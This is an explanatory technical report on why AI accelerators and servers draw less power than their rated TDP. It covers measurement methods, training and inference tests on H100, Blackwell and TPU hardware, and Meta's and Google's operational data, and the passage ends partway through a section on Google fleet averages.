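# The gap between rated TDP and the actual power draw of AI accelerators

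## What does TDP measure, and why would a chip draw less?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations of machine learning. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and they sit in servers together with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, network cards and fans. Manufacturers publish a maximum power for both the chip and the server, and the chip's is called its thermal design power (TDP). Chips and servers usually draw less than these ratings while working, and their average draw is even lower when idle hours are included.

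The gap matters most to people who cannot measure the power directly. Many estimates of the energy used to train an AI model multiply rated power by the reported hours of training, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025). Any error in the assumed power then causes the same percentage error in the energy estimate.

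### What the ratings mean

NVIDIA's *Power Primer*, a guide to testing gaming cards, defines TDP as both the most power a component may draw in a demanding "real world" application and the most heat its cooling can remove under those conditions. These are effectively the same number because a chip turns practically all its electricity into heat. TDP is a target for designing the cooling, so it is a poor guide to average draw. People also use the term loosely, for either the bare chip or the whole board. For data-center GPUs, NVIDIA's monitoring software reports the whole board's draw, and published "chip" figures are normally for the whole board too.

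The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes five levels of server power. Rated power is the number on the specification sheet, generally the sum of the components' TDPs. Maximum power is the highest draw observed at the server's largest workload. Operational power is the average draw during a typical job, and it suits training best because a training run has a fairly predictable draw. Idle power is the draw of a server that is switched on but computing nothing. Annual average power is the average draw over the whole year, including idle hours, and it determines annual electricity use.

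Two more terms describe the operator's choices. A power limit caps a chip's draw at or below its TDP. Provisioned power is the power the operator reserves for equipment when planning the building, and it can exceed the equipment's rating because planners add a margin. Racks at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, have a 70 kW supply for five servers with a combined rating of 51 kW.

### From the chip to the site

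Most of the public measurements are of one GPU, NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a maximum TDP of "up to 700W (configurable)" for the server version and 300–350 W for the plug-in card version. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, lists 5,600 W as the "typical" consumption of the eight-GPU board, although that is eight times one GPU's 700 W maximum.

The complete server, the DGX H100, has a rating of 10.2 kW. NVIDIA's parts list accounts for the extra 4.6 kW: two 56-core CPUs, 2 TB of memory, ten solid-state drives, the switches that link the GPUs, ten network cards and the fans. (The six power supplies could deliver 19.8 kW between them, but two are spares, and that total says nothing about consumption.)

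NVIDIA's (2023) design guide for a cluster of 127 such servers gives an expected peak power for each part. The servers account for about 90% of the total and the switches that connect them for 5.7%. The remaining 4% or so goes to the storage and management machines and the separate switches for storage and management traffic, with the switches drawing slightly more. The total is 1.44 MW, or 1.42 kW per GPU, which is twice the GPU's own TDP. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Operators express them as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. As Newkirk and colleagues point out, some cooling is counted as computing, because a DGX server's twelve fan modules are behind the server's own meter.

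With this many levels, the same draw can produce very different ratios. Suppose the eight GPUs in a server draw 600 W each during an hour of training, and the whole server draws 7.5 kW. If switches, storage and management add 0.9 kW per server, which is NVIDIA's expected average, and the PUE is 1.2, the site draws about 10.1 kW per server. Its capacity, based on NVIDIA's peak figures and the same PUE, would be about 13.6 kW per server.

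| Draw during the hour | Rating in the denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 4.8 kW | TDP of eight GPUs, 5.6 kW | 86% |
| Server, 7.5 kW | Rated server power, 10.2 kW | 74% |
| Server, 7.5 kW | TDP of eight GPUs, 5.6 kW | 134% |
| GPUs, 4.8 kW | Rated server power, 10.2 kW | 47% |
| Site, 10.1 kW per server | Rated server power, 10.2 kW | 99% |
| Site, 10.1 kW per server | Site capacity, 13.6 kW per server | 74% |

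The 99% figure is the most likely to mislead. An analyst who divides a site's meter reading by its number of servers gets almost exactly the server rating, and may wrongly conclude that the servers run at full power.

### Why the draw falls short

A server's rated power is the sum of its components' maximum draws, but the components do not all reach their maximum at the same time. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tried to make them do so on an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven. Continuous matrix multiplication on all the GPUs brought the server's median draw to 7.97 kW. Adding a second program that stressed the CPUs and filled most of the memory raised the median to 8.43 kW. That was still almost 1.8 kW below the 10.2 kW rating, presumably in part because the network cards and drives were lightly used.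 A little of the difference may also arise because the rating is for a different configuration. NVIDIA's parts list for the 10.2 kW server has Intel processors and 2 TB of memory, while the Brookhaven server had AMD processors and 1.5 TB.

NVIDIA's planning guide, by contrast, sets the expected average power of a DGX H100 equal to its 10.2 kW peak, noting that these servers run at or near peak utilization continuously on AI work. It sets the average for the main switches 20% below their peak. Assuming peak power is safe for choosing circuit breakers, but it is too high for estimating energy use. In the Brookhaven test, power draw stayed well below the rating even during a deliberate attempt at full load.

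A chip draws less power when less of its circuitry is switching. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a GPU's power draw into leakage, constant board power, and dynamic power from switching. The first two are present whatever the chip is doing. The standard formula for dynamic power is αCV²f, where C is the hardware's capacitance, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the activity factor, roughly the fraction of time for which a given part of the chip is active.

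Two programs can run for the same time but draw very different amounts of power. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of matrix multiplications on a GPU. In one pair, the run times were similar, but one program drew 54 W and the other 150 W. The first gave many of the chip's processing blocks less work, but the busiest block determined the run time. In another pair, poorer reuse of data in the on-chip cache raised the draw from 197 W to 236 W, because fetching data from main memory uses more energy than fetching it from cache.

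Memory-heavy work usually draws less power than arithmetic-heavy work, even though fetching data takes energy. The arithmetic units hardly switch while they wait for data, which saves more energy than the fetches use. Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026) write in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* that heavy matrix arithmetic can often reach TDP, whereas memory transfers typically fall short even at peak bandwidth.

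Small batches also lower power draw. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update, and with a small one the chip does little arithmetic for each transfer of data. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on the Brookhaven server, it drew a median of 4.68 kW with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kW with batches of 4,096. The small-batch run still used four times as much energy, because it took almost 27 hours instead of about five.

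Chips also draw less power when communication makes them pause. In large training jobs, the GPUs work in step, exchange results and wait for the slowest one. Shehabi and colleagues show the power trace of eight servers training a language model. The trace is a square wave, in which power drops on all the servers together at synchronization points and memory access periods. Power also dips on individual servers at other times, probably while they wait for values from others.

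Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded similar behavior at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Their language-model jobs began with about three minutes of loading and set-up, and the later power fluctuations became more pronounced as they added servers. During its evaluation phases, an image-generation job on 16 four-GPU servers swung between roughly 12 and 48 kW, compared with the roughly 56 kW that the CPUs and GPUs could have drawn together. Computation can also be interrupted by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state that a job can restart from.

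Servers idle between jobs. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW when idle, 18% of its rating, and Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100, about 10% of TDP. The server's percentage is higher because its other components draw a larger share of their ratings when idle. Idle time doesn't affect average power over an hour of steady training, but it can lower the average considerably over a year.

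Operators can also set a power limit below the TDP. NVIDIA's documentation for nvidia-smi, its command-line monitoring tool, says that when a GPU would exceed its limit, software reduces the clock frequency until the draw fits. A lower clock generally permits a lower voltage, and because the power formula squares voltage, power can fall faster than speed. The limit is also another possible denominator when power draw is reported as a percentage. An H100 with a 500 W limit that draws 490 W is at 98% of its limit and 70% of its TDP.

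### When a chip does reach its TDP

These causes don't always apply. An H100 will draw about its rated power when it runs large, dense matrix multiplications without waiting. In a stress test with a standard linear-algebra benchmark, Vercellino and colleagues recorded a mean peak of 696 W against the 700 W TDP. The shortfall in the Brookhaven stress test therefore comes mainly from the servers and the way their ratings add up.

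A chip can also briefly draw more than its TDP. Uptime Institute's *AI power fluctuations strain both budgets and hardware* (2025) describes spikes, some only a few milliseconds long, that push GPUs above their nominal TDP during large-scale training. This is compatible with the definition of TDP, which is a thermal figure, because metal takes far longer than a millisecond to warm up. The spikes matter for power supplies and hardware lifespan but have little effect on total energy use.

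### Four things called utilization

Much of the confusion about power comes from the word "utilization".

In NVIDIA's monitoring tool, GPU utilization is the percentage of a short sample period, at most a second, during which at least one program (a "kernel") was running on the chip. A kernel counts the same whether it uses a small part of the chip or all of it, and it still counts while it waits for memory. The 54 W and 150 W programs that Lee and colleagues compared would both register as busy for as long as they ran, so a reading of 100% doesn't show that a GPU is near its TDP.

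AI developers more often quote the share of peak computation, which is the arithmetic a model strictly needs per second divided by the most the chip could perform. The share depends on which peak is used. The H100 datasheet advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but only with sparsity, a technique that skips zeros. The ordinary peak is half that, so a job at 40% of the ordinary peak is at 20% of the advertised one. A low share does not imply low power, because moving data uses energy without adding to the count, and so does repeating arithmetic to save memory. The cache experiment also suggests this, since power rose when data reuse was worse, though Lee and colleagues did not measure the share of peak computation.

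People who run data centers may use "utilization" to mean occupancy, the share of servers that have a job. Vercellino and colleagues use the word this way and warn that it does not account for power relative to TDP. Ji and colleagues call this share "node occupancy" and use "GPU utilization" for the ratio of a chip's power draw to its TDP. A data center can therefore be correctly described as 95% utilized under one definition and 50% under the other.

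### How power is measured

The cheapest way to measure a GPU's power draw is to read the sensor on its board with software such as nvidia-smi. The sensor covers only the board, not the server's CPUs, drives and fans. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) checked the sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs against an external meter. They found an error of ±5%, not the ±5 W stated in NVIDIA's documentation, so a reading for a chip drawing 700 W could be off by 35 W in either direction. They also found that the sensor on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, samples only a quarter of the running time. One short program on an A100 produced readings anywhere from 80 W to 200 W. Errors from the missed intervals should largely average out over long, irregular jobs, but readings can be badly wrong when a load repeats in step with the sampling.

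On-board power readings can also miss short peaks. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source power meter, reports that NVIDIA's readings refresh only about ten times a second, and that until a driver update in May 2023 the software typically returned averages. Some newer products also report power for a whole module, which can include a CPU, so a "GPU" reading may cover more than the GPU.

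A meter on a server's power supplies measures the power drawn by everything inside the server, including the supplies' own losses. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, describes a calibrated laboratory meter on a four-GPU H100 server with an error of roughly 0.1%. Most operators, including Brookhaven, rely instead on the power distribution units in their racks. Readings taken minutes apart can give a sound average but miss the true peak. Latif and colleagues report that the Brookhaven readings were one minute apart, while Newkirk and colleagues report five minutes. Newkirk and colleagues also used data from a commercial operator that took readings about every two seconds. For jobs on several servers, they divided the network's reported power equally among the machines, so a "per server" figure can include power used by equipment outside the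 server.

Meters on a building's electrical panels measure everything on the circuit, often whole rows of racks with their switches and sometimes the cooling. They are useful for billing and grid planning, but calculating a chip's draw from their readings requires assumptions about everything else on the circuit.

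## What share of rated power do tested servers draw in training and inference?

In published training tests, eight-GPU H100 servers averaged between 45% and 76% of rated server power. The chips inside them can reach 95% to 99% of their own TDP in stress tests. In inference, when a trained model answers requests, a well-loaded chip may draw from about a quarter to nearly all of its TDP, depending mostly on the kind of model and how many requests it handles at once.

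### Training on H100 servers

In the Brookhaven tests, published in a journal as *Single-Node Power Demand During AI Training* (2025), Latif and colleagues trained a language model as well as the image classifier. The language model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was part of a larger model that answers questions about pictures, and they changed only that part. Over eight hours the server drew a median of 7.92 kW, or 78% of its 10.2 kW rating, and never exceeded 8.42 kW. Training therefore drew almost as much power as the stress test that loaded only the GPUs, which had a median just 0.05 kW higher.

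Latif and colleagues suggest that each of Brookhaven's five-server racks could hold a sixth server with the same safety margin. Six servers drawing 8.48 kW each, the highest stress reading, would draw no more than the combined rating of five.

Newkirk and colleagues added results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies train standard models to a set quality. Sustainable Metal Cloud ran these jobs on up to 64 eight-GPU H100 servers. The table gives the average draw per server over the whole run for eight of the nine jobs.

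| Job | Servers | Length of run | Average per server | Share of rated server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B (Brookhaven) | 1 | 8 hours | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Llama-70B (MLPerf) | 8 | 5 minutes | 7.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B (MLPerf) | 64 | 57 minutes | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Llama-70B (MLPerf) | 1 | 30 minutes | 6.78 kW | 66% |
| ResNet image classifier (MLPerf) | 1 | 13 minutes | 6.76 kW | 66% |
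| Llama-70B (MLPerf) | 64 | 2 minutes | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| ResNet, large batches (Brookhaven) | 1 | 5 hours | 5.76 kW | 56% |
| ResNet, small batches (Brookhaven) | 1 | 27 hours | 4.60 kW | 45% |

The highest averages are nearly the same on one, eight and 64 servers, which is some evidence that the Brookhaven result was not peculiar to one machine. Individual readings went higher than these averages, and one during the 64-server Llama-70B run reached 8.76 kW, 86% of the rating and more than any reading in the Brookhaven stress tests.

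The three Llama-70B rows use the same benchmark, but their averages range from 58% to 76%. The 64-server run took less than two minutes, so the low-power start-up phase presumably pulled its average down. In an eight-server ResNet run, each server drew only about 2.5 kW while starting. Start-up is less likely to explain the 66% average on one server, because that run lasted half an hour and its highest reading was only 7.32 kW. The multi-server figures also include a share of the network's power, which probably accounts for part of the difference. In a run lasting weeks, start-up would hardly affect the average.

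The large-batch ResNet run also shows why it matters whether a source reports median or average power. Its median was 6.26 kW, or 61% of the rating, but its average was 5.76 kW, or 56%. Multiplying the average by the running time gives the 30 kWh that the server used, while using the median gives about 33 kWh.

The two sets of tests used different cooling. Brookhaven cooled its server with air. The MLPerf servers sat in immersion racks, and their power was metered at the racks' power shelves, according to *Global leadership*, an account of the results by Firmus, which submitted them. Submerged servers generally need no fans, but the 10.2 kW rating is for a server with fans, so their absence may explain part of the shortfall. However, better cooling can raise the draw, because a cooler chip can sustain a higher clock frequency.

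All these results come from one type of server and a handful of models. The largest test used 512 GPUs, and every multi-server run lasted less than an hour, whereas the largest commercial models train on tens of thousands of GPUs for far longer.

### A formula for a server's draw

Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula to these measurements so that others could estimate a server's average draw without a meter:

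Y = P_idle + β × log(x) / (α + log(x))

Here Y is the average draw and P_idle is the idle power, 1.86 kW. The quantity x is the number of arithmetic operations each server performs in one training step, and α, which is 5.11, sets how quickly the curve flattens. Computation can add at most β, which is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for convolutional networks such as ResNet, which pass small filters over an image. As x grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the draw approaches a ceiling, which is 8.75 kW for language models.

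In the GPT-3 run, x was about 9.4 × 10¹⁶, whose base-10 logarithm is 17.0. The formula gives 1.86 + 6.89 × 17.0/22.1, or about 7.2 kW, against a measured 7.67 kW. Ten times as many operations would add only about 0.07 kW, so for language models the formula gives a nearly constant value of a little over 7 kW. It is more accurate than the ratings mostly because this value is close to the measured power, and the shape of the curve contributes little.

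The formula's energy estimates were wrong by an average of 11.4% on the jobs used to fit it. Multiplying the server rating by the running time gave an average error of 37%, and using the combined TDP of the eight GPUs instead gave 27%. For heavy training jobs, the server rating gives an estimate that is too high and the GPU TDP gives one that is too low. In the GPT-3 run, the server rating of 10.2 kW is 33% too high because the servers never reached it. The GPUs' combined TDP of 5.6 kW is 27% too low because it leaves out everything else in the server.

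On four further jobs, the formula's error fell to 5.4%. This was a fairly easy test, since two of the jobs were the Llama-70B benchmark on eight servers, and the fit already included that benchmark on one server and on 64. The other two trained a medical-image model. Newkirk and colleagues also left the small-batch ResNet run out of the fit because memory transfers, rather than computation, limited its speed. Its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, compared with 93% in the Llama-13B run. For the ResNet run, the formula would give about 6.2 kW, 35% above the measured 4.6 kW. The formula suits well-tuned training but will overestimate the power draw of jobs that leave the GPUs idle much of the time.

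### Language models and image generators in use

To answer a request, a language model first processes the whole prompt at once ("prefill"), which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time ("decoding"). Each decoding step loads a lot of data from memory but does little arithmetic with it.

In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU power for 40 models on A100s and H100s. In their trace of a small language model, power draw spiked at the start, when the server ran many prefills in quick succession. It then fluctuated regularly, dipping each time the GPU waited for the CPU to schedule its next work.

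Language models drew far less than TDP because decoding takes up most of the time. Energy estimates based on TDP were nearly always too high. The largest overestimate was for CodeGemma 2B, a coding model, whose estimated energy use on H100s was 4.1 times the measured value. That implies an average draw of about 24% of TDP, or 170 W. This example is extreme because a two-billion-parameter model is very small for such a large chip.

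Image and video generators drew almost the full TDP except when batches were small. They start from random noise and refine the whole picture in repeated passes, each with a lot of arithmetic. One video model hit the H100's TDP 25 times per batch, once for each pass. The common assumption that inference draws much less than TDP holds for language models but not for image and video generators. Chung and colleagues measured GPUs with a full queue of requests, so a service with quiet hours would draw less on average.

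Power draw also depends on batch size, the number of requests a GPU handles at once. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, and found that larger batches raise power draw but can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Memory often limits batch size. On one B200, a 32-billion-parameter model could handle 512 chat requests at once but only 128 long-reasoning requests, because longer answers take up more memory. With images and video, the CPU prepared inputs slowly, which kept batches small. Both limits would tend to hold a GPU below its TDP.

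*The 1/W Law* (2026) models this effect on the H100 with a curve that rises from 43% of TDP to 86%, reaching the midpoint at about 18 simultaneous requests. The paper labels the lower figure idle power, but 43% is 300 W, about four times what the Rockies laboratory measured on an idle H100. It more plausibly describes a GPU with a model loaded and very few requests. CodeGemma's 24% is lower still, so the curve doesn't fit every model. The paper's B200 figures, 430 W to 860 W, are projections that apply the same percentages to that chip's 1,000 W TDP.

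### Fixed batches and live requests

Vercellino and colleagues compared two ways of sending requests to a server with four H100s and two CPUs, running the language model Llama-3 70B. In the fixed-batch tests, the server received all its prompts at once. Its power draw rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then leveled off at 2.8 kW, or 80% of the combined 3.52 kW TDP of the GPUs and CPUs.

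In the live tests, prompts arrived at a set rate, as they would from chatbot users. In runs of 1,000 prompts, the average draw leveled off at about 2.9 kW, or 82% of rated power. In three-minute runs with a steady stream of prompts, the draw approached 2.8 kW at 25 prompts per second, with occasional sudden drops.

Once the server was busy, it drew nearly the same power for live requests as for fixed batches, although Vercellino and colleagues had expected fixed batches to draw close to TDP and live requests to average less. Live requests drew noticeably less only when they arrived slowly, and the power profile changed more between 10 and 20 prompts per second than between 100 and 1,000. A commercial operator may still keep its servers below the plateau, because each user waits longer when a server handles more requests.

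The 80% is not directly comparable with the 76% for training at Brookhaven, because Vercellino and colleagues counted only the CPUs and GPUs in both the draw and the rating. They left out memory, network cards, drives and fans.

They then simulated a year at two data centers made up of such servers, one for training and one for inference. With every server occupied, the training site's draw peaked at 73% of the rated power of its computing hardware, and the inference site's at 80%. With an average of 60% of servers occupied, draw over the year averaged 47% for training and 53% for inference. The simulations exclude cooling and, like the measurements, cover only CPUs and GPUs.

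### Newer chips

*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, October 2026) reports tests of two chips from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. The B200 has a TDP of 1,000 W and the B300 1,100 W. The power measurements cover four image models, each at its fastest setting on eight GPUs.

| Model and job | B200, share of TDP | B300, share of TDP | B300 speed relative to B200 |
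|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, inference | 97% | 95% | 1.21 |
| ViT-Large, training | 93% | 92% | 1.16 |
| EfficientNet-B4, inference | 65% | 57% | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, inference | 80% | 53% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50, training | 58% | 46% | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, inference | 76% | 36% | 0.18 |

ViT-Large is a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images. The other three models are convolutional networks. Zand and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the operations. ViT-Large uses a few very large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip fully occupied. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base use many small operations, which, by their explanation, leave the chip briefly idle in between. EfficientNet-B4 uses fewer and larger operations than those two, and the B300 came much closer to matching the B200 on it.

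Slow data loading cannot be the cause, because the testers placed the images in GPU memory beforehand. The remaining explanations are that the CPU may take too long to launch each small operation, or that NVIDIA's convolution software may not yet be well tuned for the B300. The tests cannot distinguish between the two, but Zand and colleagues propose capturing the whole sequence of operations and launching it as a unit. If the B300 were still slow, launch delays could not be the reason.

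They conclude that low draw must mean idle gaps because they assume that a chip limited by either its arithmetic units or its memory bandwidth will use its full power budget. That assumption is doubtful. Language model decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, and in the ML.ENERGY measurements chips draw well below TDP during decoding. Slow memory access could therefore account for some of the low draw on the B300 too.

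The power figures come from one of the eight GPUs, in single runs of 50 or 100 repetitions. Results varied by 2–4% between runs in spot checks, so the difference between 97% and 95% may be noise, though the difference between 97% and 36% is far too large to be. A low share of TDP also doesn't mean a GPU is efficient. While drawing 36% of its TDP, the B300 processed only a third as many ConvNeXt images per joule as the B200.

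Zand and colleagues report speed but not power for language models. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power of a 27-billion-parameter language model on a different Blackwell product, the 600 W RTX PRO 6000 card. Two cards together drew 662 W when one chat request arrived per second and 802 W at 16 per second, or 55% and 67% of their combined TDP. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, each card drew about 420 W, or 70% of its TDP. So a single continuous request was enough to reach the plateau on this card, unlike on the H100.

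Luo and colleagues also tested a coding agent, a model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results. The two cards averaged 785 W, or 65% of TDP, although they drew only about 150 W whenever the model waited for a command to finish. They drew about 800 W while generating text, which is close to the average, so the waits must have taken up little of the total time.

### Why the server falls short when its chips do not

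The Brookhaven and Rockies stress tests both used the program gpu-burn, so together they can show roughly which components draw less than the server's rating allows. At the Rockies laboratory, each H100 drew a steady 668 W, or 95% of TDP. If Brookhaven's eight GPUs drew the same, they took 5.35 kW of the server's 7.97 kW, leaving 2.6 kW for the other components. The rating allows 4.6 kW for those components. On this estimate, the GPUs account for only about 0.25 kW of the 2.2 kW gap between rated and measured power, and the other components for nearly 2 kW.

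Those components are unlikely to reach their maximum during AI work. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the two CPUs drew about half their combined TDP in all three kinds of work. Fans presumably run below full speed in a cool room.

The share of rated power that a chip draws is therefore a poor guide to the share that a server draws. Applying the 95% from the GPU test to the 10.2 kW server rating would give 9.7 kW, about 22% more than the Brookhaven server drew while running the same program.

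## What do operators of large AI clusters report?

Operators seldom publish a cluster's average draw beside its rated power, though they have disclosed much about power limits, power swings and energy per request. Google comes closest, with its researchers finding that the TDP of its AI chips was two to six times their average draw. Meta has described a site where it chose to run chips well below TDP so that it could install more of them.

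### Power swings while training Llama 3

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in a 24,000-GPU cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sudden changes in the data center's power draw "on the order of tens of megawatts". These can occur when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint or an exchange of results to finish, or when the whole job starts or stops. Meta wrote that the swings stretched the limits of the power grid and expected the problem to continue with larger models.

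The size is plausible, though a little high for this job. The Brookhaven server drew about 6 kW more when training a language model than when idle. If 2,048 such servers, enough for 16,384 GPUs, stopped training at the same time, the power draw would fall by about 12 MW. For the full 24,000-GPU cluster, the drop would be about 18 MW.

The swings show that power varies over time, but the average could be high or low. The paper's infrastructure section gives no average draw. It describes the GPUs as "each running at 700W TDP", but 700W is the chip's rating, not a measurement. It also reports that the GPUs achieved 38–43% of peak computation, but their power draw can't be determined from that figure.

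The paper helps bound how much interruptions lowered average power. The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, but Meta still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. Even if the servers had idled at Brookhaven's idle power for the other 10%, average power would have been only about 8% below the draw during steady training.

### Why Meta planned for 80% of TDP

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200s, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA CPUs. Each GPU has a TDP of 1,200 W, but Meta planned for a power limit of 960 W, or 80% of TDP.

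The site's power supply was fixed, and Meta had to decide how many chips to buy 6–12 months before they were generally available. It wanted the most computation from the whole site, which it expressed as:

T(p) = N(p) × f(p), where N(p) = P_total / g(p)

Here p is the power limit per chip and f(p) is the performance of one chip at that limit. P_total is the power available for computing equipment, and g(p) is the power to reserve for each chip, including its share of the CPUs, fans and network. N(p) is the number of chips that fit within P_total, and T(p) is the site's total performance. A lower limit reduces f(p) but increases N(p), so the best limit is the one with the highest performance per reserved watt, f(p)/g(p).

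The reserved power includes an allowance for components that don't peak together:

g(p) = 0.90 × (p + other rack power per chip + network power per chip)

(The paper's formula divides by 0.90, which would increase the reserved power. Its rack budget shows a reduction, so Meta must have multiplied.)

In that budget, 36 GPUs at 960 W take 34.6 kW. Meta counted the CPUs at full planned power and many other parts at 50% to 90% of theirs. With conversion losses, the total came to 56.0 kW, and the final allowance brought it down to 49.2 kW. The rack's maximum without any reductions was 72.1 kW, presumably with the GPUs at 1,200 W, so Meta provisioned about 68% of the maximum.

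The table compares two limits for the same 150 MW site. It lists each chip's performance relative to one H100, then the whole site's performance relative to a site of H100s.

| Power limit per GPU | GPUs that fit | Performance per GPU | Performance of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 74,000 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 960 W | 86,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Cutting the GPU power limit by 20% makes room for 16% more GPUs, because each one still needs its CPU and network equipment. Each GPU is only 4% slower, so the site's total performance rises about 11%. Meta ended up with 83,000 GPUs, fewer than the power supply allowed, because of other constraints such as the number of ports on its network switches.

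Performance falls slowly as the power limit is lowered because much of the work doesn't depend on the last few hundred watts. The GPU's memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W, though it drops by 15% at 800 W. The limit also has little effect on communication between GPUs or on matrix multiplications that do little arithmetic for each byte they load. In Meta's simulations, a 1,000 W limit reduced each GPU's performance by 5% and raised the site's total performance by 9%. At 900 W, each GPU lost 12% and the site's gain shrank to 6%.

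### What Meta changed after installation

Once the racks were running, Meta checked its plan against measurements. Ardestani and colleagues compared readings from the racks' power supplies with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors on the electrical panels that feed the racks, and found that the power supply readings were consistently too high. The 70th percentile of each minute's power supply readings matched the panel sensors best, so they used it as their measure of rack power.

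Meta then ran a benchmark training job and sampled a rack's power every three seconds. With a limit of 1,020 W per GPU, the measured power closely matched the rack's budget of about 49 kW, so Meta raised the limit from 80% to 85% of TDP, which improved performance by 2–3%. During heavy training, the rack drew nearly all its provisioned power but only about 68% of its unreduced maximum. These figures describe one rack running one benchmark, not the site's average, and the 85% is a limit on GPU power rather than a measurement of it.

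The site still could not use all of its power. Each main switchboard can supply about 3 MW, and on average the planned load left 160 kW of that unused, or about 100 W per GPU. The spare power was unevenly distributed, with 13% of the switchboards having less than 50 kW. In a large training job every GPU waits for the slowest, so the most heavily loaded switchboard limits them all. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance could make up to 10% of the power unusable.

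To recover part of it, Meta wrote a control program called Dimmer. When the load on a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its capacity, averaged over seven seconds, Dimmer gradually lowers the limits of the GPUs behind it. Meta could then set higher limits the rest of the time, because it no longer had to leave as much room for rare peaks. This added roughly another 2% to the site's performance.

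At 1,020 W each, 83,000 GPUs would draw 85 MW, or 56% of the site's 150 MW. Most of the rest is for CPUs, network switches, storage, supporting servers and cooling. Meta ran the GPUs at least 15% below TDP and had already used the power this saved to install more of them. Low draw per chip is therefore weak evidence that a site has unused power, or that it needs a smaller grid connection than its operator requested.

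Meta also found a way to suppress the power swings that had caused problems during Llama 3 training. A small program on every GPU does useless arithmetic whenever the training job pauses, and backs off when the job needs the chip again. It can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the swings from training and slowed the job by less than 3%. It must also raise average draw, since the GPUs keep computing during pauses. At a site that uses this method, a high ratio of actual to rated power would partly reflect the useless arithmetic.

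### Google's measurements of training runs

Google has published measured power for several generations of its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports average power measured while Google's models trained, along with a figure for GPT-3 obtained from OpenAI. Each figure is the power of the whole system divided by the number of accelerators, so it includes a share of the power used by the host CPU, memory, fans and network equipment, while the rating beside it is for the chip alone.

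| Model | Accelerator | System power per accelerator | Chip TDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 245 W | 450 W | 54% |
| GShard-600B | TPU v3 | 288 W | 450 W | 64% |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 289 W | 450 W | 64% |
| T5 | TPU v3 | 310 W | 450 W | 69% |
| Evolved Transformer search | TPU v2 | 208 W | 280 W | 74% |
| GPT-3 | NVIDIA V100 | 330 W | 300 W | 110% |

Because of this mismatch, the percentages overstate the chips' own draw, and GPT-3's can exceed 100%. Most of these full-scale training runs used 512 to 1,024 chips and lasted between three days and a month, so start-up should hardly affect the averages.

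Patterson and colleagues attribute the difference between GPUs and TPUs to their clocks. NVIDIA's GPUs adjust their frequency and voltage as they run and can speed up when they have power to spare, while TPU v2 and v3 had fixed clocks. A chip with a fixed clock has to stay within its TDP even on the most demanding program, so it will draw well below its TDP on ordinary ones.

*TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the next generation, reports power for the chip and its memory, excluding the rest of the server. While running Google's production applications, TPU v3 drew a mean of 220 W and a maximum of 262 W, which are 49% and 58% of the 450 W TDP given in the 2021 paper. TPU v4 drew a mean of 170 W and a maximum of 192 W, but the 2023 paper lists the TDP of both chips as "N.A." TPU v4's mean was 89% of its maximum, which shows only that its power was fairly steady.

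For comparison, the paper reports the power draw of 64 NVIDIA A100s, which have a TDP of 400 W, on two training benchmarks. The GPUs averaged 380 W each (95% of TDP) on the language model BERT and 273 W (68%) on the image classifier ResNet. On BERT, NVIDIA's software held the clock below its maximum to limit power. TPU v4's power draw was similar on the two benchmarks, at 197 W on BERT and 206 W on ResNet.

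### Google's fleet averages

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the average power of all Google's deployed machines of five TPU types over a representative month, such as October 2024. These averages include the hours when a machine has no job, which measurements of a training run leave out. Each machine has one host server and four or eight TPUs. The readings come from the machines' power supplies, with an estimated 4% added for conversion losses, and they exclude racks, network equipment and cooling.

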